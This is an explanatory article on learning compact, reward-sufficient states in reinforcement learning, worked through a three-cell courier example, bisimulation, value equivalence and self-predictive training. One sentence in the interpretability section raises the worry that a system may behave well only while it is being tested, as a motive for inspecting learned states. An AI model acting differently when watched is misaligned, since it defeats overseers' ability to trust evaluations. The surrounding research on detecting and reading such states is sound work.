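# Sufficient-state extraction in reinforcement learning: learning compact states that predict reward, and testing them against human-identified features

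## What is a state, and why compress it?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program receives a stream of data from its surroundings, usually far more than it needs for its task. Sufficient-state extraction is the attempt to reduce that stream to a small description, called a state, that predicts future reward as well as the whole stream does. Some methods learn the state while the program learns its task, and others extract it from a program that has already been trained. A natural check is to compare the state with a list of features that people think matter for the task.

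### The vocabulary

The *agent* is whatever makes the decisions. In a robot vacuum cleaner, it is the control program. At each moment the agent receives an *observation*, such as a camera frame and a bump sensor reading, and picks an *action*, such as turning left or driving on. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action, and it defines the goal. The vacuum might gain one point per gram of dust and lose fifty for running out of battery away from its dock. A *policy* is the rule that picks the actions, such as heading for the dock when the battery runs low, and it may involve chance.

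A vacuum cleaner that only chased the next gram would never go back to charge. What the agent should maximise is the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ to the return. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return when the agent starts in that state and follows the policy. It is high for a charged robot in a dusty room and low for a robot stuck under the bed.

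The *history* is every observation and action up to now. The *true state* consists of the variables of the environment that, together with the action, determine the probabilities of what happens next. In the robot's case, these are its position, its charge, and where the dust lies. Writers often use "state" more loosely. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026), a survey of learning theory, gives a robot's sensor readings and a patient's vital signs as examples of a state, but these are observations unless they capture everything that affects what happens next.

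An *encoder* is a function, usually a neural network, that turns an observation or a history into a *learned state*, typically a short list of numbers. The policy takes this state as input instead of the raw camera frames. A *probe* is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a variable from the learned state while the encoder stays frozen. If a probe can predict from the vacuum cleaner's forty internal numbers whether the battery is below a fifth of its charge, then the numbers contain that information, though the policy may not use it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, says probing is appealing because nobody can tell what such numbers stand for by looking at them.

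### Why the true state is often out of sight

Sometimes the sensors miss information the agent needs. A camera cannot see the dust behind a sofa, and a single frame of the video game Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is going. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes two common remedies, both of which replace the single observation with some part of the history. One gives the encoder a stack of the last few frames as input, and the other uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next.

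In other tasks the observation contains everything the agent needs, and the difficulty is picking it out. *On the necessity of abstraction* (Konidaris, 2019) uses chess as an example. AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess at a superhuman level in about four hours, received a board that people had already compressed into an 8 × 8 array, in which each square is empty or holds one of six types of piece in one of two colours. Its actions were the legal moves. Piece positions alone are not quite enough, because whether a player may still castle depends on whether the king has moved before, which a photograph of the board can't show. A robot at a real chessboard gets a colour image made of millions of numbers, and the image changes with the lighting, the camera angle and the style of the pieces. Konidaris includes pictures of three boards that look completely different but hold the same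 position.

Konidaris concludes that a general-purpose machine must be able to build such a task-specific description for itself. That is a strong claim about general intelligence, but the smaller point that a person or a machine has to do the compressing doesn't depend on it. Konidaris also suspects that deep networks succeed partly because they compress their input without being designed to. The policy in such a network depends only on the last layer, which pushes the earlier layers to produce a useful summary of the input. If so, many agents contain a learned state of some kind that their designers didn't plan.

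### Small for the engineer, readable for the researcher

Engineers want a small state mainly because it saves data. The cleanest result concerns a learner that keeps a table with a separate entry for every state. Suppose there are $S$ states and $A$ actions, each episode (one run of the task) lasts $H$ steps, and the learner must find, with high probability, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. In the worst case the number of episodes it needs grows as

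$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Steier calls this the sharpest known bound of its kind; the proof belongs to *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The number of states enters in direct proportion, so half the states means half the episodes. Irrelevant detail works the other way, and viciously. Every extra on-off detail that the table has to record doubles $S$, and twenty of them multiply it by about a million.

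Few modern agents use a table. A neural network applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones, so the number of states overstates how hard it is for the network to learn. The size of the state description still matters. For agents whose predictions are a weighted sum of $d$ features, one well-known algorithm needs on the order of $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, again according to Steier, so the number of episodes grows with the cube of the number of features. There is no comparable formula for arbitrary deep networks.

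Compression also helps an agent generalise, which means behaving well in situations it never met in training. Echchahed and Castro give the example of a self-driving car. The car can detect the colour of the buildings and the kind of trees along the road, but to drive it needs the positions and speeds of other vehicles, the traffic lights, the signs and the pedestrians. A policy that never receives the colour of the buildings cannot learn to depend on it, so a car trained in two cities has a better chance of driving well in a third. But compression can go too far. Echchahed and Castro point out that too much information in the state slows learning, while too little rules out the best policy, however long the agent trains.

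Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, have a different reason to care. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. They worry about safety, because tests of behaviour alone may miss a system that behaves well only while it is being tested. In a reinforcement learning agent, the learned state is an obvious place to look, since everything the policy takes into account has to pass through it. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) points out that a readable state also lets a person trace a bad decision to the feature the agent got wrong, and correct that feature while the agent is running.

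Small and readable are different properties, but smallness helps readability because a person can keep track of five variables more easily than five hundred. People can also easily misjudge which variables to include. Raman and colleagues note that in Minigrid, a family of small grid puzzles that researchers use as a test bed, the door's location matters only if the agent can first get the key. Whether a feature matters depends on what the agent can do later, and a person who labels single pictures may not think that far ahead.

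### Armstrong's proposal: force the features in, then look for them

People can also first decide which features a network must use, then look for them inside it. *Force neural nets to use models, then detect these* (Stuart Armstrong, 2021) proposed this as one of six research sketches in the series *AI Safety Subprojects* on the AI Alignment Forum. Armstrong holds that human values reside partly in our mental models of what might happen, which we grade as good or bad, so a machine would need access to those models to learn the values. Because human brains are messy, artificial agents looked like an easier place to practise finding such models. But most deep reinforcement learning agents are model-free, so they have no component whose job is to predict the environment. In agents that do have one, it is easy to find because the builders have labelled it.

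Armstrong suggests two ways to force this. In the first, a network plays a game and must also answer questions about features specified in advance, such as how many spaceships are on the screen. Training also rewards simplicity, which Armstrong hopes will lead the network to use one set of categories for both tasks. In the second, the network sees the game but does not play it. It advises another player that can react only to the specified features, so it has to translate the screen into those terms. Researchers would then search for the model inside the network with tools like OpenAI Microscope, which displays what each neuron in an image classifier responds to. Armstrong wants to know whether the model sits in one place or spreads across the network, how stable it is, and whether the network reuses it for other purposes.

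The sketch reported no experiments, and readers raised objections under it. One wrote that counting spaceships takes only pattern recognition, whereas a model should predict something. This reader suggested searching for parts of the network whose activity predicts the later activity of the spaceship counter, an idea that Armstrong welcomed. Another brought up CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The simple rule "if the pole leans left, go left" works for a wide range of masses, so the agent doesn't need to encode the pole's mass. This objection is harder to deal with, because the mass is a real property of the system that any physicist would list, yet a good agent can lack it. A state that only has to support one good policy can leave out the mass, but a state that had to predict the reward under *any* sequence of actions would probably need it,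 because the mass affects when the pole falls.

Researchers have since tried both halves of the idea, though not necessarily with Armstrong's sketch in mind. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) tried the forcing half by training policies of the form $\pi(s) = f(g(s))$, where $g$ turns an image into features that people have specified and $f$ sees only those features, much like Armstrong's second player. Training $g$ requires labels that give the right features for an image, and these are expensive to collect. Earlier methods assumed a label for every situation the agent met in training, often millions of them. *LICORICE* used 500 or fewer in three environments and 5,000 or fewer in two harder ones, without losing performance. People still had to choose the features, but Raman and colleagues have now automated much of that too. Their algorithm takes a list of candidate features and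 picks the ones the agent needs to tell apart situations that call for different actions. It recovers sets that experts had put together by hand.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Using probes, they could read from the agent's internal numbers which direction it would later push a box off a given square. When they altered those numbers, the agent's behaviour changed to match. This partly answers the complaint about spaceships, since these features concern the future.

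### The courier world

Sokoban is already too big to check by hand. A much smaller world is enough to show most of the ideas, and its rules are short:

- There are three cells in a row, numbered 1 to 3, and the courier has two actions, left and right.
- A move past either end leaves the courier where it is.
- Being in cell 1 loads a parcel.
- Going right in cell 3 with a parcel pays a reward of 1 and removes the parcel. Nothing else pays.
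- The wall is red or blue at random at each step, whatever the courier does.

The courier can be in cell 2 or cell 3 with or without a parcel, but in cell 1 it always has one. That makes five combinations of position and parcel, and two wall colours bring the total to ten situations. The best policy is to go right with a parcel and left without one, which earns one reward every five steps. At a discount factor of 0.9, the value of standing in cell 3 with a parcel is $1/(1-0.9^5) \approx 2.44$, and each further step from the reward multiplies the value by 0.9.

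| Situation | Left leads to | Right leads to | Value under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3, parcel | Cell 2, parcel | Cell 3, no parcel, reward 1 | 2.44 |
| Cell 2, parcel | Cell 1, parcel | Cell 3, parcel | 2.20 |
| Cell 1, parcel | Cell 1, parcel | Cell 2, parcel | 1.98 |
| Cell 2, no parcel | Cell 1, parcel | Cell 3, no parcel | 1.78 |
| Cell 3, no parcel | Cell 2, no parcel | Cell 3, no parcel | 1.60 |

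The table has no column for the wall's colour, because the colour changes neither the rewards nor the moves. The colour is a distractor, a part of the observation that varies without affecting reward. An encoder that drops it reduces ten situations to five, which halves the number of episodes the courier needs, according to the formula for tables.

If the parcel is in a closed bag, the camera shows only the cell and the wall. A picture of cell 2 could then come from a courier with or without a parcel, and these two situations have different values. The history is enough to tell them apart. After its first visit to cell 1, the courier has a parcel exactly when it has been in cell 1 since it last went right in cell 3. A learned state can store whether the courier has a parcel as a single yes or no and discard the rest of the history.

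Now take an encoder that outputs only the value in the last column. A single number is about as small as a state can be, and this one identifies the situation completely because the five values all differ. But a person who sees 1.78 learns nothing about parcels or cells. A very simple probe could still recover whether there is a parcel, because every situation with a parcel has a value above 1.9 and every situation without one has a value below it. The same kind of probe would fail on the cell. From lowest to highest, the values belong to cells 3, 2, 1, 2 and 3, so no cut-off points can divide them into one range per cell. A researcher testing for "parcel" and "cell" might conclude that the state captures the parcel but not the cell, which would be wrong because the number determines both.

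A reader can spot the mistake in a table of five rows. There is no such table for a car or a language model, so we have to work out what a state must contain to predict reward, how to get it from raw experience or from an agent someone else trained, and how to check it against what people say matters.

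## When is a compressed state sufficient for predicting reward?

Someone who has tossed a bent coin a hundred times, and wants to know how likely heads is on the next toss, only needs the number of heads. The order of the tosses adds nothing. Statisticians call such a summary a *sufficient statistic*. A function $T$ of the data $X$ is sufficient for predicting $Y$ if

$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid T(X))$$

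For a reinforcement learning agent, the data are the history and the encoder serves as $T$. The full history is always sufficient, so the difficulty is finding a state that is both sufficient and small. Whether a state is sufficient also depends on what $Y$ is, and "future reward" can mean several different quantities. In the courier world, some of these quantities require five groups of situations, while one requires only a single group.

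### Reward after any sequence of actions

Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give a strict definition. Let $s$ be a situation with all its details and $\phi(s)$ the learned state that the encoder produces from it. The learned state is *reward-predictive* if there are functions $g_1, g_2, \dots$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_t] = g_t(\phi(s), a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

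for every situation, every number of steps $t$ and every sequence of actions. Someone who has $\phi(s)$ can then forecast the expected reward at any later step, and going back to $s$ would not improve the forecast. Call such a state *reward-sufficient*, and *minimal* if it keeps no distinction that it could drop and stay sufficient.

The definition covers all actions, including foolish ones, so it doesn't depend on which actions the agent would take. In CartPole, a sufficient state would probably have to include the pole's mass.

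Two action sequences are enough to find the groups in the courier world. "Right, right, right" earns a reward at the first step from cell 3 with a parcel, at the second step from cell 2 with a parcel, and at the third from cell 1. It never earns a reward from a state without a parcel. "Left, right, right, right" earns a reward at the fourth step from cell 2 without a parcel, because the courier picks one up in cell 1, but earns nothing from cell 3 without a parcel. So all five combinations of cell and parcel need different learned states. The wall's colour doesn't affect these rewards, so five groups are also enough.

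### Bisimulation: checking one step at a time

There are infinitely many action sequences, so nobody can check them all. *Bisimulation* replaces that check with one on single steps. Sort the situations into groups. The sorting is a bisimulation if any two members $s_1$ and $s_2$ of the same group satisfy, for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s' \in G} P(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in G} P(s' \mid s_2,a)$$

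Here $R$ is the expected immediate reward and $P$ is the probability of the next situation. The two members don't have to lead to the same next situation, only to the same groups with the same probabilities. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a dishwashing robot, which can group situations by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, and ignore the kitchen wallpaper.

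By induction, the one-step conditions are enough to predict reward over any number of steps. The first condition covers one step. Now suppose that, for every sequence of $t-1$ actions, all members of a group have the same expected reward. Take two members of one group and a sequence of $t$ actions. After the first action, both have the same chance of being in each group. Which member of that group they reach doesn't matter, because all its members have the same expected reward for the remaining $t-1$ actions. Both expected rewards are therefore the same weighted average over groups.

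If the rules of the world are known, the conditions also give a way to find the groups, which is to split situations first by their immediate reward and then repeatedly by which groups they can reach in one move. In the courier world, only cell 3 with a parcel can give an immediate reward, so it forms one group and everything else forms another. Cell 2 with a parcel splits off next because it is the only remaining situation that can lead to the rewarded group in one move. Cell 1 then splits off because the courier can move from there to cell 2 with a parcel. Finally, cell 2 without a parcel separates from cell 3 without one, because only cell 2 is next to cell 1. Another round produces no new splits, leaving the same five groups.

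Bisimulation is a slightly stricter requirement than reward prediction. Lehnert and Littman show this with a five-state example. State A always leads to C, where every step gives a reward of 0.5. State B leads with equal probability to D, where every step gives 0, or to E, where every step gives 1. The expected rewards from A and B are identical (0, then 0.5 forever), so a reward-predictive state can merge them, although the merged state loses the difference in risk. A bisimulation must keep A and B separate because they lead to different groups of states.

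Merging A and B becomes harmful if we change the example slightly so that there are two actions. In C, both actions give a reward of 0.5. In D, the first action gives 1 and the second gives 0, and in E the rewards are swapped. Every fixed sequence of actions still averages 0.5 per step from both A and B. But an agent that can see whether it has landed in D or E will choose the rewarded action and get 1 per step from B, twice what it can get from A. Predictions for fixed action sequences leave out this benefit of reacting to what happens. Bisimulation keeps A and B separate, so it is the safer standard for an agent that has to act on its state. The problem does not arise in a world without chance, such as the courier's world without its wall.

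### Weaker requirements

An agent might not need to forecast the reward of every possible action sequence. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, put five requirements in order. Most of them concern *action values*: the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$ from then on. As *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates them, from strictest to loosest, two situations may share a group only if they have the same:

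- rewards and probabilities of reaching each group (bisimulation, which Li and colleagues call model-irrelevance)
- action values under every policy
- action values under the best policy
- best action, and value of that action
- best action

Any grouping that satisfies one line also satisfies the lines below it, though the second line follows from bisimulation only if the policies treat members of a group alike. If a policy reacts to the wallpaper, the wallpaper can affect the return. A grouping that satisfies a lower line may not satisfy the ones above it. Mahadevan (2026) points out in *Universal Decision Learners* that two states can share an optimal value without being bisimilar, so a grouping built from optimal values alone may lose information about what happens next.

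In the courier world, by contrast, the first four requirements all produce five groups, because the five combinations of cell and parcel have five different values under the best policy. The last requirement produces only two, because the best action is to move right with a parcel and left without one.

Lehnert, Littman and Frank give an even more lopsided example in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (2020). Their agent moves around a grid of nine cells and receives a reward of 1 when it enters the right-hand column. To predict reward, it needs to know which column it is in, so the cells must be divided into three groups. To maximise reward, it only needs to keep moving right, so one group is enough. With a single group, the average reward for moving right is 1/3, because the move is rewarded from three of the nine cells. The agent can therefore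 act optimally but can't predict when the reward will come. If the reward then moves to the left-hand column, the three column groups are still useful, but the agent can't use the single group to tell when it has arrived.

Keeping only the best action can also prevent a planner from finding a good policy. For example, an agent delivering a parcel might reach a fork where the left road leads to a customer who pays 10, while the right road earns an extra 0.1 along the way but leads to a customer who pays 1. The best action at both doors is to hand over the parcel, so grouping states by best action merges the doors. A planner that uses these groups averages the two payments, values both doors equally, and goes right for the extra 0.1. The groups can still express the good policy, which is to go left at the fork and hand over the parcel at the door, but the planner can't find it by comparing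 values.

This explains how *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* can list the loss from such groupings as zero and also report the theorem that they do not always preserve the optimal policy. The zero refers to the best policy that the groups can express, while the theorem concerns the policy that a planner finds. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman, 2006) reports a similar problem for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values by trial and error, which can settle on a bad policy when the groups preserve only the best action. Requiring the best action to have the same value throughout each group removes the problem, since the customers who pay 10 and 1 then belong to different groups. The courier happens to avoid the problem without this requirement, because a planner that lumps all the parcel situations together still finds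 that going right with a parcel sometimes earns a reward and that going left never does.

### One policy, one number

Many agents estimate only the return under their current policy. Lehnert and Littman call a state *value-predictive* if it is enough to predict that return. In the courier world, the policy "always go right" has a return of 1 from cell 3 with a parcel, 0.9 from cell 2 with a parcel, 0.81 from cell 1, and 0 from cells 2 and 3 without a parcel. The last two situations can therefore be merged, leaving four groups. Predicting the return after each possible *first* action, followed by "always go right", requires five groups again, because an agent without a parcel picks one up if it first steps left from cell 2 but not if it first steps left from cell 3.

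The policy "always go left" never earns anything. An encoder that outputs the same constant for every situation predicts its return perfectly.

| What the state must preserve | Groups | What merges |
|---|---|---|
| Every difference in the observation | 10 | Nothing |
| Expected reward after any actions | 5 | The two wall colours |
| Action values under the best policy | 5 | The two wall colours |
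| Return under "always go right" | 4 | Also cells 2 and 3 without a parcel |
| Best action | 2 | Everything with a parcel, everything without |
| Return under "always go left" | 1 | Everything |

"Predicts future reward" means little without specifying which rewards and under which actions. For a single policy, the expected return from a given situation is one number, however complicated the world is. A self-driving car's situation might take millions of numbers to describe, yet an encoder that outputs only the expected return of the car's current policy is sufficient for predicting that return. A reader would learn almost nothing about the situation from that number, because a car approaching a red light and a car stuck behind a lorry could have the same expected return.

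An agent can't even tell from the single number when the reward will arrive. A return of 0.81 could mean a reward of 1 two steps from now or a reward of 0.81 at once. Relying on this number can also keep an agent from improving its policy. Lehnert and Littman give an example in which two states have the same action values under a policy that chooses at random, although their best actions differ. An agent that merges the two states can't learn to act well in both unless it changes its learned state as its policy changes. A reward-predictive state separates the two from the start.

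### Models that only need the right values

The same choice comes up for agents that learn a model of their world, meaning estimates of the rewards and of the transition probabilities. A model that is right about everything has to be right about the wallpaper too. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose to judge a model only by the calculations that the agent will use it for. The central one is the Bellman update. It takes a guess $v$ of how much each situation is worth and looks one step ahead under a policy $\pi$:

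$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

where $\pi$ picks the action $a$ and the world (or the model) supplies the reward and the next situation $s'$. Choose a set of policies and a set of functions $v$. A model is *value equivalent* to the world for those sets if it gives the same result as the world for every policy and every function in them.

Adding policies or functions rules out more models, and with enough of them only the true model is left. If the rewards are known, this takes as many suitably independent policies as there are actions and as many independent functions as there are situations. The courier has two actions and ten raw situations, so that means two policies (such as "always left" and "always right") and ten functions. The model then has to get the wall's colours right too, which defeats the purpose of compressing the state.

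Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, fix this by giving up the arbitrary functions. They require only that every chosen policy has the same value in the model as in the world:

$$\tilde v_\pi(s) = v_\pi(s) \quad \text{for every situation } s \text{ and every chosen policy } \pi$$

Many models can meet this requirement even when the set contains all policies. If some part of the situation never affects the values, that part can behave in any way in the model. For courier policies that ignore the wall, a model in which the wall stays red forever meets the requirement. Yet Grimm and colleagues proved that if a model gives the correct values for all policies, then a policy that is best in the model is also best in the world. This holds even if the set includes only deterministic policies, which never choose at random.

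A smaller set of policies may leave out the one that is best in the real environment, and the model may then undervalue that policy. For example, a model that only has to be right about "always go right" can predict anything about going left. It can also predict that a courier without a parcel moves from cell 3 to cell 2 when it goes right, since both situations are worth nothing under that policy. A planner that relied on this model could fail to find that going back for a parcel is worthwhile.

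MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games and Atari games, plans with a learned model that doesn't have to reconstruct the screen. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training loss is an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence, which helps explain why such a model can work. Modifying MuZero based on this theory brought a small but significant improvement on Atari games. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) addresses the reverse problem of recovering the dynamics from an agent's action values.

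### When the agent can't see the true state

The definitions so far assume that $s$ contains everything relevant. If the courier carries its parcel in a closed bag, a single camera image doesn't contain all of that information. The history can replace $s$ in each definition, but it grows with every step, so the agent has to decide what to keep.

A *belief state* is a list of probabilities, one for each possible true state, given the history. Suppose the courier starts in cell 2 with an even chance of having a parcel. Its belief puts 0.5 on "cell 2, parcel" and 0.5 on "cell 2, no parcel". After a step right, the same probabilities apply to cell 3, and the expected reward of another step right is 0.5. After that step the courier certainly has no parcel, whether or not a reward came. In general, when the agent takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$, the new belief is

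$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A belief state keeps everything the history can say about the future. To compute it, though, the agent needs to know in advance which true states exist and how they behave, and a learner usually doesn't.

*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) describes the agent's situation by predictions about what the agent can observe, without using hidden states. A *test* is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "reset, then see 1", and its prediction is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. A *predictive state representation* is a set of tests whose predictions determine the predictions of all other tests.

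Their example has five hidden states in a row. The action "float" moves the system one place left or right at random (at either end it may stay put), and "reset" sends it to the far right. The agent sees 1 when it resets from the far right and 0 otherwise. Right after a reset, the probability that another reset gives a 1 is 1. After one or two floats it is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it keeps falling towards 0.2 with more floats. A memory of fixed length can't predict this exactly, because the agent may float for longer than the memory lasts. A belief state can, using five probabilities. The predictions for two tests are also enough: "reset, see 1" and "float, see 0, reset, see 1". These predictions are consecutive numbers in the falling sequence, and each consecutive pair determines the next number.

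However, updating the two predictions takes a nonlinear formula. Littman and colleagues' construction uses a simpler linear formula but needs five tests here. They proved that linear updates never require more tests than the smallest hidden-state model has states.

*Causal states* start from the histories themselves. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ belong to the same causal state exactly when they give the same probabilities for everything that follows:

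$$P(\text{future} \mid h) = P(\text{future} \mid h')$$

Zhang and colleagues trace the idea to Crutchfield and Young (1989). Despite the name, the definition is about prediction. For the courier with the closed bag, two histories that end in cell 2 are equivalent if both make it certain that there is a parcel, even if the routes were very different.

Predictive and causal states are designed to predict observations, which need not include reward. Littman and colleagues do not reserve an observation for reward. When the bag is closed, future camera images depend on the courier's cell and moves, but not on whether it has a parcel. A state that predicts the images perfectly would therefore need only three groups, one per cell, and would omit whether the courier has a parcel, which decides the reward. If reward counts as an observation, the state must also track the parcel, and the number of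 groups returns to five. If the courier starts with an even chance of having a parcel, the state needs two more groups, for cells 2 and 3 with the parcel still uncertain.

A state that predicts observations can also keep more information than it needs to predict reward. The courier's wall changes colour at random at every step, so its current colour doesn't help predict the next image, and even a state that predicts images can drop it. If the wall kept its colour for ten steps on average, the colour would help predict the next image, and the number of groups would double even though the rewards stayed the same. Other distractors with a pattern, such as a video playing in the background, also add information that the state has to keep.

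### One grouping, many codes

The recipe for causal states also works for reward. Put two histories in the same group exactly when the expected reward after every sequence of actions is the same. A reward-sufficient state can't merge histories from different groups, because it would have to give one forecast where two are needed. Every reward-sufficient state is therefore at least as fine as this grouping. Anyone who has such a state can work out the group from it, but not the other way round. This makes the coarsest sufficient grouping unique, and Mahadevan proves a general version for any fixed set of predictions that a grouping must preserve. (Grouping by best action is an exception when two actions tie for best, since a situation with a tie could join either group.)

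Different encoders can use different numbers for the same groups. One courier encoder could output the cell and a yes or no for the parcel. Another could number the groups from 1 to 5, in any of 120 orders. A third could output the value under the best policy, and a fourth could scramble all this into five hundred numbers that nobody can read. All four are equally sufficient and draw the same distinctions. When Zhang and colleagues report that a finite set of causal states is "unique up to isomorphisms", they mean that the groups and the moves between them are fixed, though their labels can vary.

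A comparison with human features can therefore determine whether the state distinguishes parcel from no parcel, but there may be no single number in the state that represents the parcel. The choice of code can also change the result of a simple test. In the earlier example, A leads to C and B leads to D or E. If each state has its own coordinate, the expected next code is $(0,0,1,0,0)$ after A and $(0,0,0,0.5,0.5)$ after B, so a linear predictor has to distinguish A from B. If the code for C is instead halfway between the codes for D and E, the expected next codes are equal and the predictor no longer has to distinguish them. Picking the fewest variables from a list that people have named is a separate problem, because the groups need not match any of the named variables.

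### Nearly sufficient states

*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) treats the internal features of a deep network as a grouping of states, with the remaining layers estimating values from it. In practice, two camera images almost never produce exactly the same internal numbers, so researchers have to allow some tolerance, and the smallest grouping is then no longer unique. Suppose five courier situations have values of 2.44, 2.20, 1.98, 1.78 and 1.60 under the best policy, and situations can be grouped together if their values differ by at most 0.25. Only neighbouring values are close enough to merge, so at least three groups are needed. There are three ways to form them, leaving 2.44, 1.98 or 1.60 on its own. Rounding the values to fixed steps makes the grouping unique again, but which situations merge then depends on where the steps are placed.

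How wrong can the forecasts of a nearly sufficient state be? Lehnert and Littman answer this for linear forecasts. In their setup each action $a$ has a matrix $M_a$, which predicts the next learned state from the current one, and a vector $w_a$, which predicts the immediate reward. Let $\varepsilon_r$ be the largest error in the immediate reward and $\varepsilon_p$ the largest error in the expected next learned state. Let $W$ and $M$ be the sizes of the largest vector $w_a$ and the largest matrix $M_a$, where size means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The error in the expected reward at step $T$ is then at most

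$$\varepsilon_r + \varepsilon_p W \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} M^t$$

If $M$ and $W$ are both 1, the errors add up. With one-step errors of 0.01, the forecast for the tenth step is off by at most 0.10. If $M$ is larger than 1, the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens even in the courier world if each of the five groups has its own coordinate, because each matrix then contains five ones and $M = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. With the same one-step errors, the bound for the tenth step is about 25, although the reward is never more than 1. The actual error can be much smaller, since the courier's moves do not magnify errors. The bound guarantees that forecasts become exact as the one-step errors go to zero, but it may be too loose to be useful for a particular agent looking many steps ahead.

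## How is such a state learned from experience?

The groups in the courier world came directly from its table of rules. A learner usually has only recordings of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, and must train an encoder whose states pass the one-step checks of bisimulation on those recordings.

### The basic recipe

Most methods are variations on one procedure. For every recorded step:

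1. The encoder $\phi$ turns the history $h_t$ into a learned state $z_t = \phi(h_t)$.
2. A reward network $\hat r$ predicts the reward from $z_t$ and the action $a_t$.
3. A transition network $g$ predicts the next learned state, and training compares this prediction with $z_{t+1}$, which the encoder computes from the next history.
4. Gradient descent, which nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error, adjusts all three networks together.

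The quantity to reduce is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat r(z_t,a_t) - r_t\big)^2 + \lambda\,\big\lVert g(z_t,a_t) - z_{t+1}\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two errors. The first corresponds to the reward condition of bisimulation, and the second to its transition condition. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, call such states self-predictive, and found the same idea behind many of the twenty or so kinds of method they compared.

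The reward network is optional if the agent also learns action values from $z$. Ni and colleagues proved that a state which predicts its successor and gives the right action values under the best policy already determines the expected reward:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = Q(z,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(z',a')\big]$$

Going right from cell 3 with a parcel is worth 2.44 to the courier and leads to a situation worth 1.60. We can calculate the delivery reward from these two values as 2.44 − 0.9 × 1.60 = 1.00.

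Chance makes the second error harder to interpret. Suppose the agent received a parcel in cell 1 only half the time. The best prediction would lie midway between the codes for "parcel" and "no parcel", and even that prediction would leave some error. Training could reduce this error by moving the two codes closer together, which is harmless if the codes stand for wall colours but not if they stand for parcels. Ni and colleagues show that the squared error equals the error that matters only in worlds without chance. In other worlds it is an upper bound on that error, which concerns only the average next state.

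The recordings also have to include the actions that distinguish one state from another, because the loss is computed only on recorded actions, even though reward-sufficiency is defined over all of them. If a courier always goes right, its data contains no left moves, so nothing in it distinguishes cell 2 without a parcel from cell 3 without one.

### Why the state can collapse

Here the encoder produces its own prediction target, whereas in ordinary prediction the target comes from the world. This allows a trivial solution in which $\phi$ outputs the same constant for every history, $g$ outputs that constant too, and the next-state error is zero.

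Reward prediction rules out a constant encoder as soon as the data contain different rewards for the same action, but the encoder can still give most situations the same code. For example, it could output 0.001 for cell 3 with a parcel and 0 for the other four combinations. A steep enough reward network would still predict every reward correctly, and no next-state error would exceed 0.001, so the loss would be almost zero even though four different situations share a code.

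The usual remedy is a *stop-gradient*. Training treats the target $z_{t+1}$ as fixed, so it can improve the prediction but can't change the target. The target comes either from the current encoder or from a slowly updated average of its past weights. A constant encoder still has zero error under this rule, but training no longer drifts towards it. Ni and colleagues proved this for linear networks trained in very small steps, with the transition network always fitted as well as possible. The remaining error is then uncorrelated with the current learned state, so every update to the encoder's weights is at right angles to the weights themselves and turns them without shrinking them.

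The proof doesn't cover deep networks, so Ni and colleagues also ran experiments. On simulated walking robots, the encoder produced 50 numbers that initially varied independently. Many of them became redundant and the returns dropped when training had no stop-gradient, and adding one reduced both problems. On 20 Minigrid puzzles, only the slowly averaged target kept the numbers independent, which the theory doesn't predict. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about stop-gradients in a model simple enough to solve exactly.

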